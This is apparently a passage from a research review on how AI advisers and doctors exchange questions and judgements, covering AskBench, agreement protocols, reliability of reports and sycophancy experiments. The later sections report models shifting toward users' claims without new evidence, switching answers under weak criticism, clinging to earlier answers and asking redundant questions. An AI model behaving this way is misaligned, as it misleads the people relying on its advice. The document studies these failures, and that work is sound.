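Better questions alone barely improved the play of these two models. Grand and colleagues scored players from 0 to 1 on how accurately they targeted ships. Llama 4 Scout scored 0.37, and choosing its questions by information gain added only about 0.02. When the researchers also used the possible boards to choose its shots and to decide when to ask, its score rose to 0.76, above GPT-5's unaided score of 0.72. Llama 4 Scout had been getting useful answers but not drawing the right conclusions from them.

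Huang and colleagues isolated this failure in the game Twenty Questions by giving different models the same completed set of questions and answers. Stronger models still identified the hidden object more reliably. In the logic problems, by contrast, models answered correctly once they had all the missing facts, so their poor results came from not asking for enough information.

Both kinds of failure affected the result in the legal benchmark. Zhang and colleagues scored how well predicted verdicts agreed with the court's, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Claude Opus 5's results are below.

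| What the model received before predicting the verdict | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|
| Incomplete consultation | 0.43 |
| Incomplete consultation, then questions that missed the decisive facts | 0.39 |
| Incomplete consultation, then questions of its own choice | 0.52 |
| Incomplete consultation, then questions that recovered the decisive facts | 0.56 |
| Complete consultation | 0.65 |

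Recovering the decisive facts closed a little over half of the gap between the incomplete and complete versions. Zhang and colleagues note that the remaining gap may partly reflect how the dialogue presented the information. When its questions missed the decisive facts, the model made worse decisions than when it asked none, as did GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Receiving an answer can also make a model decide more often without making it more accurate. Qwen made a diagnosis in 67.6% of cases after receiving the fact it had asked for, and in 57.1% after receiving a random one. Yang and Wu treat this increase as inconclusive. About a third of the diagnoses were wrong either way, so a doctor should not assume that a recommendation is more reliable because the system asked her something first.

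### Training models to ask

Ordinary training and testing give a model little reason to ask, because most questions contain everything needed to answer them. Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, developed AskBench, a benchmark that turns such questions into conversations. A language model removes important details from a question or makes them vague, and lists what is missing. A second language model then plays the user, revealing a detail only if the tested model asks for it, and marks the final answer. Of the benchmark's 800 questions, 400 are incomplete in this way and 400 include confident false statements that the tested model has to correct.

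Zhao and colleagues used the same kind of list to train Qwen2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, by reinforcement learning. During the conversation, the model received 1 point for a question that covered every missing detail and 0.8 for one that covered some. It lost 0.8 for a question that covered none and 2 for answering too early. At the end, it received 1 point for a correct answer and lost 1 for a wrong one, or 2 if it was still asking questions.

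The following table shows the results for incomplete questions.

| Model | Correct answers | Answers given after obtaining every missing detail | Conversations with a redundant question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5% | 11.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.7% | 12.4% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B before training | 33.2% | 21.4% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B after training | 61.5% | 67.9% | 3.0% |

The training clearly taught the model to ask for missing information, but it is less clear how much of the gain in accuracy came from asking, because the model also became better at answering complete questions. On one set of medical exam questions, its accuracy rose from 65% to 94%. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached almost the same accuracy on the incomplete questions while rarely obtaining every missing detail, so many of those questions could be answered without all the details. The two larger models in the table are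 from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### The burden of questions

A common objection to asking questions is that it takes up people's time, and the trained model does ask too many. On a separate set of tasks that were already clear, Qwen2.5 7B answered immediately every time before training but only 62.5% of the time afterwards. The published rates for clear tasks are all multiples of one eighth, so they probably rest on very few tasks. The problem was more serious in a version trained to correct false statements, which asked at least one redundant question in 46% of conversations containing such statements. The rewards help explain this because they penalise questions that miss the point but not the time that relevant ones take. Zhao and colleagues suggest adjusting how readily a model asks according to how much interaction users can manage.

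There are several simple ways to account for the time spent asking. The first is to assume that every question takes the same amount of time. If asking about the drug takes one minute, asking all 1,000 patients takes nearly 17 hours and produces 80 more correct choices, or one for every 12.5 minutes. The follow-up about pain at night goes only to the 160 patients on the drug and produces one more correct choice for about every 6 minutes. Most hospitals would accept spending this much time on a serious treatment, but it would be hard to justify for a choice between two similar painkillers.

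Grand and colleagues' γ instead reduces the value of any decision that has to wait. In the two-treatment example, asking about the drug is worthwhile if γ is above 0.80 / 0.88, or about 0.91. This suits emergencies and other situations where delay is the main drawback of asking.

A third approach is to limit the number of questions, so that asking one now means giving up the chance to ask a better one later. Battleship players could ask up to 15 questions. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4o used nearly all of them when they decided for themselves, and Llama 4 Scout tended to ask them all at the beginning. People and GPT-5 asked about eight and saved some for later in the game. A limit can also be too tight. In a stricter version of AskBench that allowed only one round of questions, the trained model's accuracy on incomplete questions fell from 61.5% to 27.1%.

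None of these approaches works well if it treats all questions as equally burdensome. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark does this, although real questions differ in effort, delay, invasiveness and risk. The doctor can say in seconds whether she already knows of a new drug, but asking the patient takes longer, and a blood test may take a day. A question the doctor can answer from memory can therefore be a better choice than a more informative test.

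Huang and colleagues found that models often obtained more of the necessary facts when they spread the same number of questions over several turns rather than asking several at once, since each answer could guide the next question. Zhang and colleagues limited their models to one question per turn to encourage clearer replies. A short form may still be quicker for routine facts that the system needs for every patient.

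Needless questions also make people less careful with the useful ones. The hospital staff who typed meaningless characters to get past medication alerts might do the same with an adviser that questions them about every patient. The adviser can reduce this risk by asking only when the answer could change its recommendation. If the 5% and 60% figures for the drug hold at every level of the model's output, the answer could change the recommendation only when the model gives A a probability between about 30% and 92%.

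## Exchanging judgements when the information itself cannot be shared

A doctor who cannot describe a patient's reaction to touch can still tell the model what she concludes from it. Suppose the figures for the drug in the two-treatment example apply to this reaction instead. The model estimates an 80% chance that treatment A is better. After examining the patient, the doctor replies that she puts the chance at 25%.

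The model can calculate how strong her evidence is from her number, without being told what she noticed. The model's odds for A were 4 and hers are 1/3, so her evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1/12. This calculation works only if she started from the model's 80% and weighed the reaction correctly. Since the 1970s, theorists have studied what such exchanges can achieve and how much they require of the two parties.

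### Why two rational people end up agreeing

In 1976, the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that two people with the same prior beliefs cannot "agree to disagree". If they update by Bayes' rule on different evidence, and their resulting probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities must be equal. Something is common knowledge when both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end.

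*Rational Dialogs* (Polemarchakis, 2016) gives a short version of the proof. Suppose it is common knowledge that the doctor's probability is 25%. Then her evidence would lead her to 25% in every situation that common knowledge leaves open, so the average over all those situations is 25%. By the same reasoning, the other person's number equals the average over the same situations, so it must also be 25%.

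Aumann's theorem doesn't explain how people would reach common knowledge. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis published a procedure for this in 1982 and restate it in *Rational Dialogues* (2023). Two people take turns announcing their probability for the event. After each announcement, the listener discards every possibility in which the speaker would have announced a different number. If there are finitely many possibilities, the announcements eventually stop changing, and the two then agree.

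Their 1982 example has nine equally likely states, numbered 1 to 9. The event is that the true state is 3 or 4. The first person knows only which of the groups {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9} contains the true state. The second knows only which of {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {9} contains it. The true state is 1, so the event has not happened, but neither person can tell.

| Turn | Speaker | States the speaker considers possible | Announcement | What the announcement rules out |
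|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First person | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 | 7, 8 and 9, which would have led to 0 |
| 2 | Second person | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1/2 | 5 and 6, which would have led to 0 |
| 3 | First person | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 | 4, which would have led to 1 |
| 4 | Second person | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 | Nothing more |

The third announcement repeats the first, yet it changes the second person's mind. After the second turn, both know that the state is between 1 and 4. If it were 4, the first person would have started with {4, 5, 6}, would now have only 4 left, and would announce a probability of 1. By repeating 1/3, the first person shows that it isn't 4. The second person is then also left with states 1, 2 and 3, and moves from 1/2 to 1/3.

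Someone who keeps her estimate after hearing a different one can be giving new information, because she has considered what the other estimate implies and it hasn't changed her view. This is true only if she has considered it, since people may also repeat an opinion to apply pressure.

Readers can't tell from a transcript alone which of these happened. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis prove that any finite series of announcements could come from two perfectly rational people, as long as nobody contradicts a claim of complete certainty. Wild swings or stubborn repetition therefore don't by themselves prove that somebody reasoned badly. Anyone judging the exchange also needs to know how the cases turned out.

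### A protocol for a model and a doctor

The procedure from 1982 requires both people to share a correct prior and to work out what the other would have announced in every possible situation. No doctor can do this, and for realistic problems a computer usually can't either. Collina and colleagues replace perfect rationality with a condition one can check against past cases.

In their agreement protocol, a model and a person discuss a series of cases. The model goes first and gives a probability based on its inputs. The person replies with her own, which can draw on the model's probability and on everything she has observed. They take turns until two successive probabilities differ by less than a tolerance ε. Both then learn the outcome y before the next case. In the two-treatment example, y is 1 if A was better and 0 if B was.

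Both parties have to be "conversation-calibrated". This means that each party must be calibrated not just overall but separately for every number the other party might have given just before. Let p be a party's prediction in some round and q the other party's prediction in the previous round. Then, for every pair of values v and v′,

sum of (p − y) over all cases with p = v and q = v′ = 0

For example, when the model gives 80% and the doctor then replies 40%, A should be better for 40% of those patients. The same should hold when the model gives 20% and she replies 40%.

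A person can be calibrated in the ordinary sense without being conversation-calibrated. Suppose the model gives A a 95% chance of being better for half of the patients and 65% for the other half, correctly in both cases, and the doctor always replies 80%. She is calibrated, because A is better for 80% of all patients. But she isn't conversation-calibrated, because she ignores the model's estimates. She still says 80% when the model has just given 95%, although A is better for 95% of those patients.

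Conversation calibration still requires much less than full rationality. A Bayesian with a correct prior satisfies it automatically, but a party can also achieve it without a prior, even if the cases do not come from a stable population. It concerns only a party's own prediction and the last one it received, whereas a perfect reasoner would use the whole conversation. If both parties round their predictions to ten levels, the condition divides the cases in each round into 100 groups. Using every message in a six-message conversation would divide them into a million.

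Collina and colleagues also give a procedure for using any existing model in these conversations. The first message is the model's original prediction. Its later messages depend on the outcomes of past cases in which the conversation reached the same round and the person had just given a similar number. If A was better for 40% of the patients for whom the doctor replied 25%, the model's next prediction will settle near 40%, which corrects for her exaggeration without anyone having to point it out.

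The weakness of this procedure is that it uses the patient's record only for the first message, then relies on the person to have taken the model's first number into account. With the doctor who always replies 80%, the model's second prediction would also be 80% for everyone, and its expected squared error would rise from 0.1375 to 0.16. A designer could also base later predictions on the model's first output, but this would divide the past cases into more groups, with fewer in each.

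### Why disagreement reduces the error

If both parties are conversation-calibrated, they cannot disagree for long, because every round of disagreement makes the predictions more accurate. Take 100 patients for whom the doctor gave 25% and the model then gave 40%. Since the model is conversation-calibrated, A was better for 40 of them. The mean squared errors are

doctor: 0.40 × 0.75² + 0.60 × 0.25² = 0.2625

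model: 0.40 × 0.60² + 0.60 × 0.40² = 0.24

The difference is 0.0225, the square of the 0.15 gap between the two predictions. In general, when a conversation-calibrated party departs from the last number by some amount, the mean squared error falls by the square of that amount.

A disagreement of at least ε therefore reduces the error by at least ε² in the cases concerned. As long as the parties still disagree in at least a share δ of all cases, the average error over all cases falls by at least ε²δ in each round. The error cannot start above 1 or fall below 0. With enough past cases to learn from, the parties thus settle all but a share δ of their cases within

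1 / (ε²δ) rounds

If ε and δ are both 0.1, the two parties come within ten percentage points of each other in 90% of cases after at most 1,000 rounds.

Collina and colleagues credit Scott Aaronson with proving a bound of the same order in 2005 for two perfect Bayesians with a common prior. The bound was important because it did not depend on the number of possible states. But his method for carrying out the exchange requires computation that grows faster than exponentially as the tolerance shrinks.

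The figure of 1,000 rounds is a worst case. It assumes that the error starts at 1 and falls by the smallest possible amount each time. In the two-treatment example, the model's error starts at 0.16 and cannot fall below about 0.102, the error of someone who has both parties' information. The same argument then gives a limit of about 60 rounds.

Even 60 messages is far more than this example needs. The doctor replies 25% for the 160 patients who react to touch and about 90% for the other 840, and that one reply reduces the error to 0.102. The model then gives the same number as she did, and the conversation ends after three messages.

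A doctor may find it easier to name a treatment than a probability. In another version of the protocol, the parties state only the action they prefer, and stop when each considers the other's choice at most ε worse than its own. This lowers the bound to roughly 1/(εδ), or 100 rounds, because each round of disagreement increases the value of the chosen actions by at least ε, rather than ε², in the unsettled cases.

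The bound for actions also doesn't depend on the number of possible outcomes. If the parties instead exchanged a probability for each of ten diagnoses, the bound for numerical predictions would rise from 1,000 rounds to 10,000.

Exchanging actions can help a doctor who uses her knowledge badly. The doctor who is right for only 710 patients chooses B for the 160 who show the telling sign and, without good reason, for 210 others. After the model recommends A, she replies B for all 370. A is better for 62% of these patients, so the model recommends A again. Suppose she then reconsiders, accepting A for the 210 and repeating B for the 160. A is better for only 25% of the 160, so a model that has learned this from past cases will switch to B. She ends up right for 880 patients.

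As in the example with nine states, the repetition gives the model new information. If she had insisted on B for all 370 patients, her second reply would have added none.

### How the parties can agree and still be wrong

None of this guarantees information aggregation, which means reaching the judgement the parties would reach if they pooled everything they know. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example in which the outcome depends on whether two hidden bits are equal. In a medical version, the model knows whether a patient has a genetic marker, and the doctor knows whether the patient reacts to touch. All four combinations are equally common.

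| | No reaction to touch | Reaction to touch |
|---|---|---|
| No marker | B is better | A is better |
| Marker | A is better | B is better |

Treatment A is better half of the time whatever the model sees, and also whatever the doctor sees. Both therefore give 50% and agree immediately, without learning anything from each other. If they had pooled their two facts, they would have been certain of the right treatment. More rounds would not help, because neither would have a reason to give a different number.

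In other cases the conversation would reach a better answer if it went on longer. The following table adapts an example by Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis to 80 patients. The model sees one of three patterns in the record, and the doctor notices one of three signs. Each entry shows how many of the patients with that combination do better on A.

| | Sign 1 | Sign 2 | Sign 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern 1 | 9 of 12 | No patients | 0 of 24 |
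| Pattern 2 | No patients | 3 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| Pattern 3 | 0 of 24 | 8 of 8 | No patients |

Suppose the patient has pattern 1 and sign 1. The model puts the probability of A at 9 in 36, or 25%, and would have given the same figure for either of the other patterns. The doctor, who sees only the sign, also arrives at that figure. If the rule is to stop when the two numbers match, the conversation ends here and the patient receives B.

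But the doctor would have been certain if she had noticed sign 2 or sign 3, so the model can infer from her 25% that she noticed sign 1. With one more round, the model would move to 9 in 12, or 75%, and recommend A. So the parties may still have something to learn from each other when their numbers match. *Collaborative Prediction* has the parties exchange a fixed number of predictions for every case instead of stopping at the first match.

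The result can also depend on who goes first. In an example by Polemarchakis, one party knows the row and the other knows the column of a table with six equally likely cells. Each entry below is the probability of the event in that cell. The last entry here is 1/2, but almost any value would work.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

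The true cell is at the top left, where the event is certain. If the party who knows the row starts, it announces 1/3. It would have announced 1/2 for the other row, so the second party can identify the cell and announces 1. If the party who knows the column starts, it announces 1/2, as it also would for column 2. The other party then arrives at 1/2 whichever row it has seen, so they agree.

So no fixed order is best for every task. Collina and colleagues have the model give its judgement first, while some designs ask for the person's first. A designer with enough past cases could test both orders.

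Polemarchakis also shows that a public statement can make the outcome worse even if it contains only facts that both parties already know. In his example, one party's announcement of 1/2 is informative because that party would have announced 1/3 or 0 in other circumstances. The public statement rules out those circumstances, so the party would announce 1/2 in every remaining case. The announcement then reveals nothing, and both parties stay at 1/2 even though the event is certain.

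### When agreement does pool the information

The genetic marker and the reaction to touch are useless separately and decisive together. *Collaborative Prediction* gives a condition that rules out such cases. It considers three families of prediction rules, of which one uses only the model's inputs, another uses only what the person observes, and the third can use both. The families satisfy the weak-learning condition if the following holds for every possible population of cases:

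if some rule that uses both sources has a lower squared error than the best constant prediction, then some rule that uses only one source does too.

The learning is "weak" because the rule that uses one source may be only slightly better than a constant prediction, even if the rule that uses both is nearly perfect. In the parity example, the best constant prediction is 50%, with a squared error of 0.25. The rule that uses both sources reduces this error to zero, but no rule that uses only one source reduces it at all.

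Under the weak-learning condition, if neither party can improve on the agreed prediction alone, no joint rule can improve on it either. Suppose that, among all the patients for whom the model and the doctor settled on 70%, some joint rule could predict outcomes better than a prediction of 70% for everyone. By the condition, the model or the doctor would then have a rule of their own that also does better. A party that learned as well as it could from past cases would already have used that rule, and the prediction would not have stayed at 70%.

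This argument requires more of the parties than conversation calibration does. Each party must predict at least as well as the best rule in its own family, for every combination of its own number and the one it has just received. A doctor who notices a useful sign but doesn't know how to interpret it would not meet this requirement.

Rules that add up weighted features satisfy the weak-learning condition. With such rules, a long enough exchange makes the parties about as accurate as the best weighted sum of both parties' features, although neither sees the other's. This guarantee is weaker than full information aggregation. It holds in the parity example but doesn't help there, because no weighted sum of the two facts predicts with better than 50% accuracy.

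The guaranteed improvement can also be slow. For two perfect Bayesians, the bound on the remaining gap to the best weighted sum shrinks with the sixth root of the number of rounds, so halving the bound takes 64 times as many rounds.

Frongillo and others proved earlier that Bayesians fully aggregate their information when it consists of "substitutes", meaning roughly that each party's information is less useful once the other's is known. Weak learning is a less demanding condition, but this kind of argument still requires it. Collina and colleagues prove that whenever the condition fails, there is a population in which neither party alone can improve the predictions, although a joint rule could.

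#### Why one prediction from each side is not enough

*Collaborative Prediction* proves that a simpler method, using a formula to combine one prediction from the model and one from the doctor, can fail even when the best rules are all weighted sums. The proof uses a case in which one party knows only the error in the other's information.

For example, suppose a measuring device adds a random error to the true value. The doctor sees the reading, and the model has a log of the device's errors. True values average 50, errors average 0, and the two have the same variance. If the reading is 70, the doctor's best estimate is 60, because half of the deviation from 50 is probably error. The logged error is 15. The model cannot infer anything about the true value from the error alone, so its estimate is 50, as it would be for any other error.

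No formula can recover the true value from 50 and 60, since neither number reflects the logged error. In a conversation, the model can infer from the doctor's 60 that the reading was 70, subtract 15, and reply with the correct value, 55.

Collina and colleagues mention a related result by Peng, Garg and Kleinberg that a formula combining fixed predictions must sometimes do worse than the worst source, unless it follows the same source every time. A formula may still work well for a particular hospital's patients, and it takes less of the doctor's time, but it can use only the information in the first predictions.

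### What the theory assumes about people

The theorems apply to people who meet their assumptions, but neither *Tractable Agreement Protocols* nor *Collaborative Prediction* tests whether real people do. Earlier experiments suggest that many people would fail at the first step.

If someone is conversation-calibrated, the answer she gives after seeing the AI's prediction is on average at least as accurate as the prediction. The participants who estimated ages from photographs did not meet this condition, since they were still less accurate than the AI after seeing its recommendation. Radiologists who treat an AI's reading of an X-ray as independent of their own are also unlikely to meet it.

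A hospital can check this for its own doctors if it records the model's prediction, the doctor's reply and the outcome of each case. It can group past cases by prediction and reply, then compare the reply with the outcomes in each group. If it rounds both to "low", "medium" or "high", there are only nine groups to check.

If only the model is conversation-calibrated, each of its later predictions is still at least as accurate, on average, as the doctor's reply just before it. But a later prediction can be less accurate than the model's first, as in the example of the doctor who always replied 80%. An organisation should therefore compare the final predictions with the first ones to check whether the conversation improved them.

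#### Outcomes after every case

The protocol also assumes that both parties learn the outcome of each case before the next one begins. In the two-treatment example they can't, because nobody sees how a patient would have done on the other treatment. The protocol is better suited to predictions whose outcome becomes known whatever the doctor decides, such as whether a biopsy will find cancer when every patient has one. Even then, results may arrive weeks later, after she has seen many other patients.

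The number of cases needed is another obstacle. For numerical predictions, Collina and colleagues show that on the order of 1/(ε⁶δ³) cases is enough. With ε and δ both at 0.1, this is a billion cases, before multiplying by a constant. A doctor who discussed 1,000 patients a year with the model would need a million years to reach that number. With both at 0.3, it falls to about 50,000 cases.

For actions, the corresponding term is 1/(ε²δ²), or 10,000 when ε and δ are both 0.1, but it is multiplied by other factors that grow quickly with the number of actions and outcomes. These figures cover the worst sequence of cases, and ordinary patients should be easier to learn from. A hospital could also pool the conversations of many doctors, but the model would then learn what a reply of 25% means from the average doctor, and some doctors' replies deserve more weight than others'.

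#### A shared goal

Finally, both parties must pursue the same goal. If they exchange probabilities, they must honestly predict the same outcome, and if they exchange actions, they must use the same measure of how good each result would be.

If a doctor names B only because her patient dreads a side effect of A, a model without this information may misinterpret her choice. Such cases also make her other choices less informative to the model, because she sometimes names B for patients who show no sign that it would work better for them. The next time she names B because of a patient's reaction to touch, the model will give her judgement too little weight.

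Fear of blame can distort the exchange in the opposite direction. If a doctor accepts A only out of fear of blame, the record shows no disagreement.

Asking the doctor for a probability as well as a choice would help in both cases, because it separates what she believes from what she wants or fears. It also helps if the system has asked about the patient's preferences beforehand.

Even when the doctor and the AI share a goal, few doctors would continue beyond a handful of messages, and the theorems do not guarantee agreement that quickly. A designer therefore has to decide in advance what happens if they still disagree. The doctor could decide on her own judgement, or the AI could offer a set of plausible options, which does not require agreement on one answer.

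## How far the AI should move when the person disagrees

A doctor who disagrees with a model's recommendation may give a reason, such as a new drug, but the model usually cannot check it. The model is useless as a second opinion if it changes its recommendation whenever she objects, but what she knows cannot improve its advice if it never does. How far it should move depends on what she reports and how often reports of that kind are right.

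### A report that may be mistaken

In the two-treatment example so far, the model could learn for certain whether the patient had started the drug. In practice, it has only the doctor's report. The patient may have confused the drug with a similar one, or the doctor may have misheard the name. Suppose doctors report the drug for 90% of the patients who have started it and 20% of those who have not, and that these rates are the same whichever treatment is better. For the 1,000 patients for whom the model gives A an 80% chance, the numbers are as follows.

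| | Drug reported | Drug not reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | 188 | 612 | 800 |
| B is better | 124 | 76 | 200 |
| Total | 312 | 688 | 1,000 |

The 188 patients in the first cell consist of 36 of the 40 who have started the drug and 152 of the 760 who have not. A is better for 188 of the 312 patients with a report, so the report lowers the probability that A is better from 80% to about 60%, and the model should still recommend A. The likelihood ratio of the report is 0.235 / 0.62 = 0.38, which makes it much weaker evidence than knowing that the patient has started the drug, which has a ratio of 1/12.

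The report is weak evidence because most patients have not started the drug, so many patients could report it falsely. Of the 312 reports, 168 are mistaken. A model that treated every report as true would give A a 25% chance of being right and recommend B for all 312 patients who made one. It would be right for 736 of the 1,000 patients, compared with 800 if it ignored the reports.

If false reports were rarer, the model should change its recommendation. Let f be the share of patients not on the drug for whom the doctor reports it anyway. B becomes the better choice when

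4 × (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × f) < 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × f

This holds when f is below about 11%. If f is 5%, a model that switched to B after every report would be right for 838 patients.

The content of a report often indicates which error rate applies. A patient's vague memory of a new pill is less reliable than a name the doctor has read on the packet. If doctors who have read the packet make this mistake for only 1% of patients not on the drug, and the 90% stays the same, their report lowers A to about 29%. The model should then recommend B. A hospital could estimate such rates by comparing past reports with pharmacy records.

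### Why repeating a report adds nothing

Suppose the model keeps recommending A, and the doctor mentions the drug again. If the model counts this as independent evidence, it multiplies its odds for A by 0.38 a second time. The odds fall to 0.57, or about 36%, and it wrongly switches to B. The repetition adds no new evidence about the patient, because if the doctor misheard the drug's name, both of her statements contain the same mistake. The model would be making the same kind of error as the doctor who counted the blood test twice.

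Confirmation from a separate source does count. If a pharmacy record also shows the drug, and its errors are independent of the doctor's and equally frequent, A falls to about 38% and B is the right choice. The figure is slightly above 36% because both sources are evidence about the treatments only insofar as they show whether the patient has started the drug. A cannot fall below 25%, its probability when the patient has certainly started the drug, however many sources confirm it. A model that multiplied the odds of A by 0.38 after every objection would reach 18% on the third.

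The AI should weigh an objection by its content and reliability, not by how often the person repeats it. A repeated objection can still contain something new. The doctor may have gone back to the patient, or she may have considered the AI's reasons and found that they don't change her view. The AI should ask which has happened.

A doctor's disagreement can be evidence even when she gives no reason. Like a silent override, it is stronger evidence if she seldom disagrees without good cause. A model with data on her past disagreements should adjust for them once, as conversation calibration requires. Without such data, it should ask for her reason.

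### How readily models accept what users claim

An AI is sycophantic when it shifts towards a user's view because the user holds it, with no new evidence. A simple test is to disagree with a model and see whether it changes its answer, but this also counts changes that a sensible adviser would make. Better experiments vary the evidence behind the user's claim, or compare the change with a standard such as Bayes' rule.

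In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave multiple-choice exam questions to two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5). They then added a sentence to questions that a model had answered correctly. The sentence supported a plausible wrong answer and attributed it to the user, an unnamed acquaintance, a professor, a textbook or another source.

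The models adopted a wrong answer more often when it came from a credible source than from the user. They also followed a source more often when the researchers gave it a higher accuracy rate. When the user and a more credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually chose the source's. But an unsupported claim had more effect when it came from the user than from an acquaintance.

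Shapira and colleagues also checked whether the models were trying to please the user. In some cases they told the models that the user would see the answer, and in others that only a private grader would. The user's false claim had about the same effect either way. This suggests that the models treated the claim as evidence and gave it too much weight, at least on factual questions.

If so, making a model less sycophantic may also make it less willing to accept good evidence. In a further comparison, the model had initially got half of the questions wrong, and for these the suggested answer was correct.

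| Model | Adopted the user's suggestion | Adopted the suggestion of a source described as reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

A hospital that looked only at the first column would choose Opus 5, but that model also ignored most suggestions from reliable sources. Sonnet 5 distinguished more between suggestions from reliable sources and unsupported suggestions from users, with a gap of 20 percentage points compared with 6 for Opus 5, but it adopted more than three quarters of the unsupported ones. The doctor needs a model that responds to a name on a packet but not to her insistence, and neither model's results show this.

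Instructions to avoid sycophancy made models less sycophantic, but also less likely to follow reliable sources, even though the instructions mentioned only the user. The two reductions were closely correlated. Shapira and colleagues then took two small open-weight models and, in each, set to zero the 1,000 weights, out of billions, that seemed to contribute most to sycophantic answers. The models became less sycophantic and performed about as well as before on general tests, but they also accepted fewer correct answers from reliable sources. The two behaviours therefore seem to depend partly on the same weights, at least in small models.

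These experiments used questions that a model could answer without the user's help, whereas a doctor reporting on her own patient has information that the model cannot get elsewhere. She deserves more trust about that patient than a user guessing at an exam answer, so a low adoption rate on exam questions is not a suitable target for a medical adviser. Zhao and colleagues' benchmark has the same limit, because its false statements leave the facts of the original problem intact, which gives the model a chance to detect the mistake.

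Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, judged models against Bayes' rule, so they did not need to know the correct answers. They asked models how probable an outcome was, and how likely a piece of evidence would be if the outcome did or did not occur. From these figures they calculated what a model's probability should be after it saw the evidence, and compared that with the probability it gave. They then added an opinion attributed to either a third party or the user, and counted as sycophancy any extra shift when the opinion came from the user.

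All six models in the main comparison, most of them small, shifted further when an opinion was attributed to the user than when it was attributed to a third party. On average, attributing it to the user multiplied the odds by about 1.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 3.2 for Llama 3.2 1B. If a model would give 80% after hearing a third party's opinion, it would give 81% or 93%, respectively, if the opinion were the user's.

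Sycophancy doesn't always make a model's final probability less accurate. If the model has already moved too far towards the user's view, moving further adds to its error, but if it has moved too little, the extra shift can correct it by accident. A test that measures only the final error can therefore miss sycophancy.

Atwell and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B on the answers that came closest to Bayes' rule. The extra effect of the user's opinion fell from a factor of 3.2 to 1.1, but the effect of a third party's opinion rose from almost nothing to a factor of about 1.9. The combined effect therefore fell only from 3.2 to 2.2, and it rose when they asked for probabilities in a different way. A second training method, which rewarded the more consistent of two answers, reduced the combined effect with both ways of asking. Anyone judging such training should therefore check how far unsupported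 opinions move the model in total, as well as whether it favours the user's.

Checking a model against Bayes' rule also shows only whether its probabilities are consistent with each other. A model built on the wrong assumption that doctors never make false reports could satisfy the rule and still recommend B too often.

### Overreaction to criticism and attachment to an early answer

Models can give criticism too much weight and also favor their earlier answers too strongly. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) studied both tendencies, mainly in Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model. The model chose between two possible latitudes for a city, received advice supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, and then made a final choice. The researchers invented the advice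 so they could control whether it agreed with Gemma's first answer. They also varied whether Gemma could see that answer when making its final choice.

When the first answer was hidden, opposing advice changed Gemma's confidence about 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule would imply, while agreeing advice changed it by almost the right amount. With two options and an independent adviser, the ideal rule is to switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than your confidence in your own answer, but Gemma switched much more readily than that.

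| Stated accuracy of the opposing advice | Confidence below which switching is right | Confidence below which Gemma usually switched |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Gemma usually switched its answer when contradicted by advice that was right only 50% of the time, no better than a coin toss, unless its confidence in that answer was above 77%. In the two-treatment example, opposition from an independent adviser who is right 70% of the time should lower confidence in A from 80% to about 63%, which still favors A. A model that behaved like Gemma would probably switch to B.

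After opposing advice, Gemma changed its answer in 39% of cases when it could see its first answer, compared with 85% when that answer was hidden. Even when the advice contained no recommendation, seeing the answer raised Gemma's confidence to about 21 percentage points above the ideal level. But when the researchers planted a wrong first answer to a very easy question, Gemma corrected it about three quarters of the time, so it wasn't simply copying what it saw.

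These two errors partly cancelled out. After opposing advice, Gemma's confidence in its first answer was on average 30 points too low when that answer was hidden and 9 points too high when it was visible. A model's earlier replies are visible in ordinary conversation, so its attachment to them may hide its overreaction to criticism. Kumaran and colleagues also found both errors in GPT-4o. Gemma and GPT-4o are older models, and the large gap between Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 suggests that newer ones may err in different directions.

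### When the facts arrive over several messages

A doctor may mention the blood test first, the patient's other illnesses next and the drug only in her third message. She need not disagree with the model for it to have to revise what it has already told her. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how well models do this. They split instructions for tasks such as writing code or solving arithmetic problems into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per message.

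Across 15 models, six tasks and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, average performance was 39% lower than when models received the whole instruction at once, even though the scoring favoured the longer conversations by letting a model make several attempts and counting its best one. The first version of the study, *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), gives scores for each model. GPT-4.1's scores, out of 100, are below.

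| How the model received the instruction | Code | Database queries | Arithmetic problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording in one message | 96.6 | 93.0 | 91.7 |
| All the pieces as a list in one message | 88.7 | 86.5 | 89.7 |
| The pieces over several messages | 72.6 | 46.0 | 70.7 |

When models received all the pieces together as a list, they kept 95% of their original performance on average, so most of the loss came from receiving the pieces separately rather than from the rewording of the instruction. Models often guessed at missing details, gave a full answer too early and then relied on it. The two reasoning models in the study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, had the same problem.

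Performance also became less consistent. Laban and colleagues repeated every task ten times for each model. The models' best results fell by only 15%, but the gap between their good and bad results more than doubled. For a doctor, the same facts could lead to A in one conversation and B in another.

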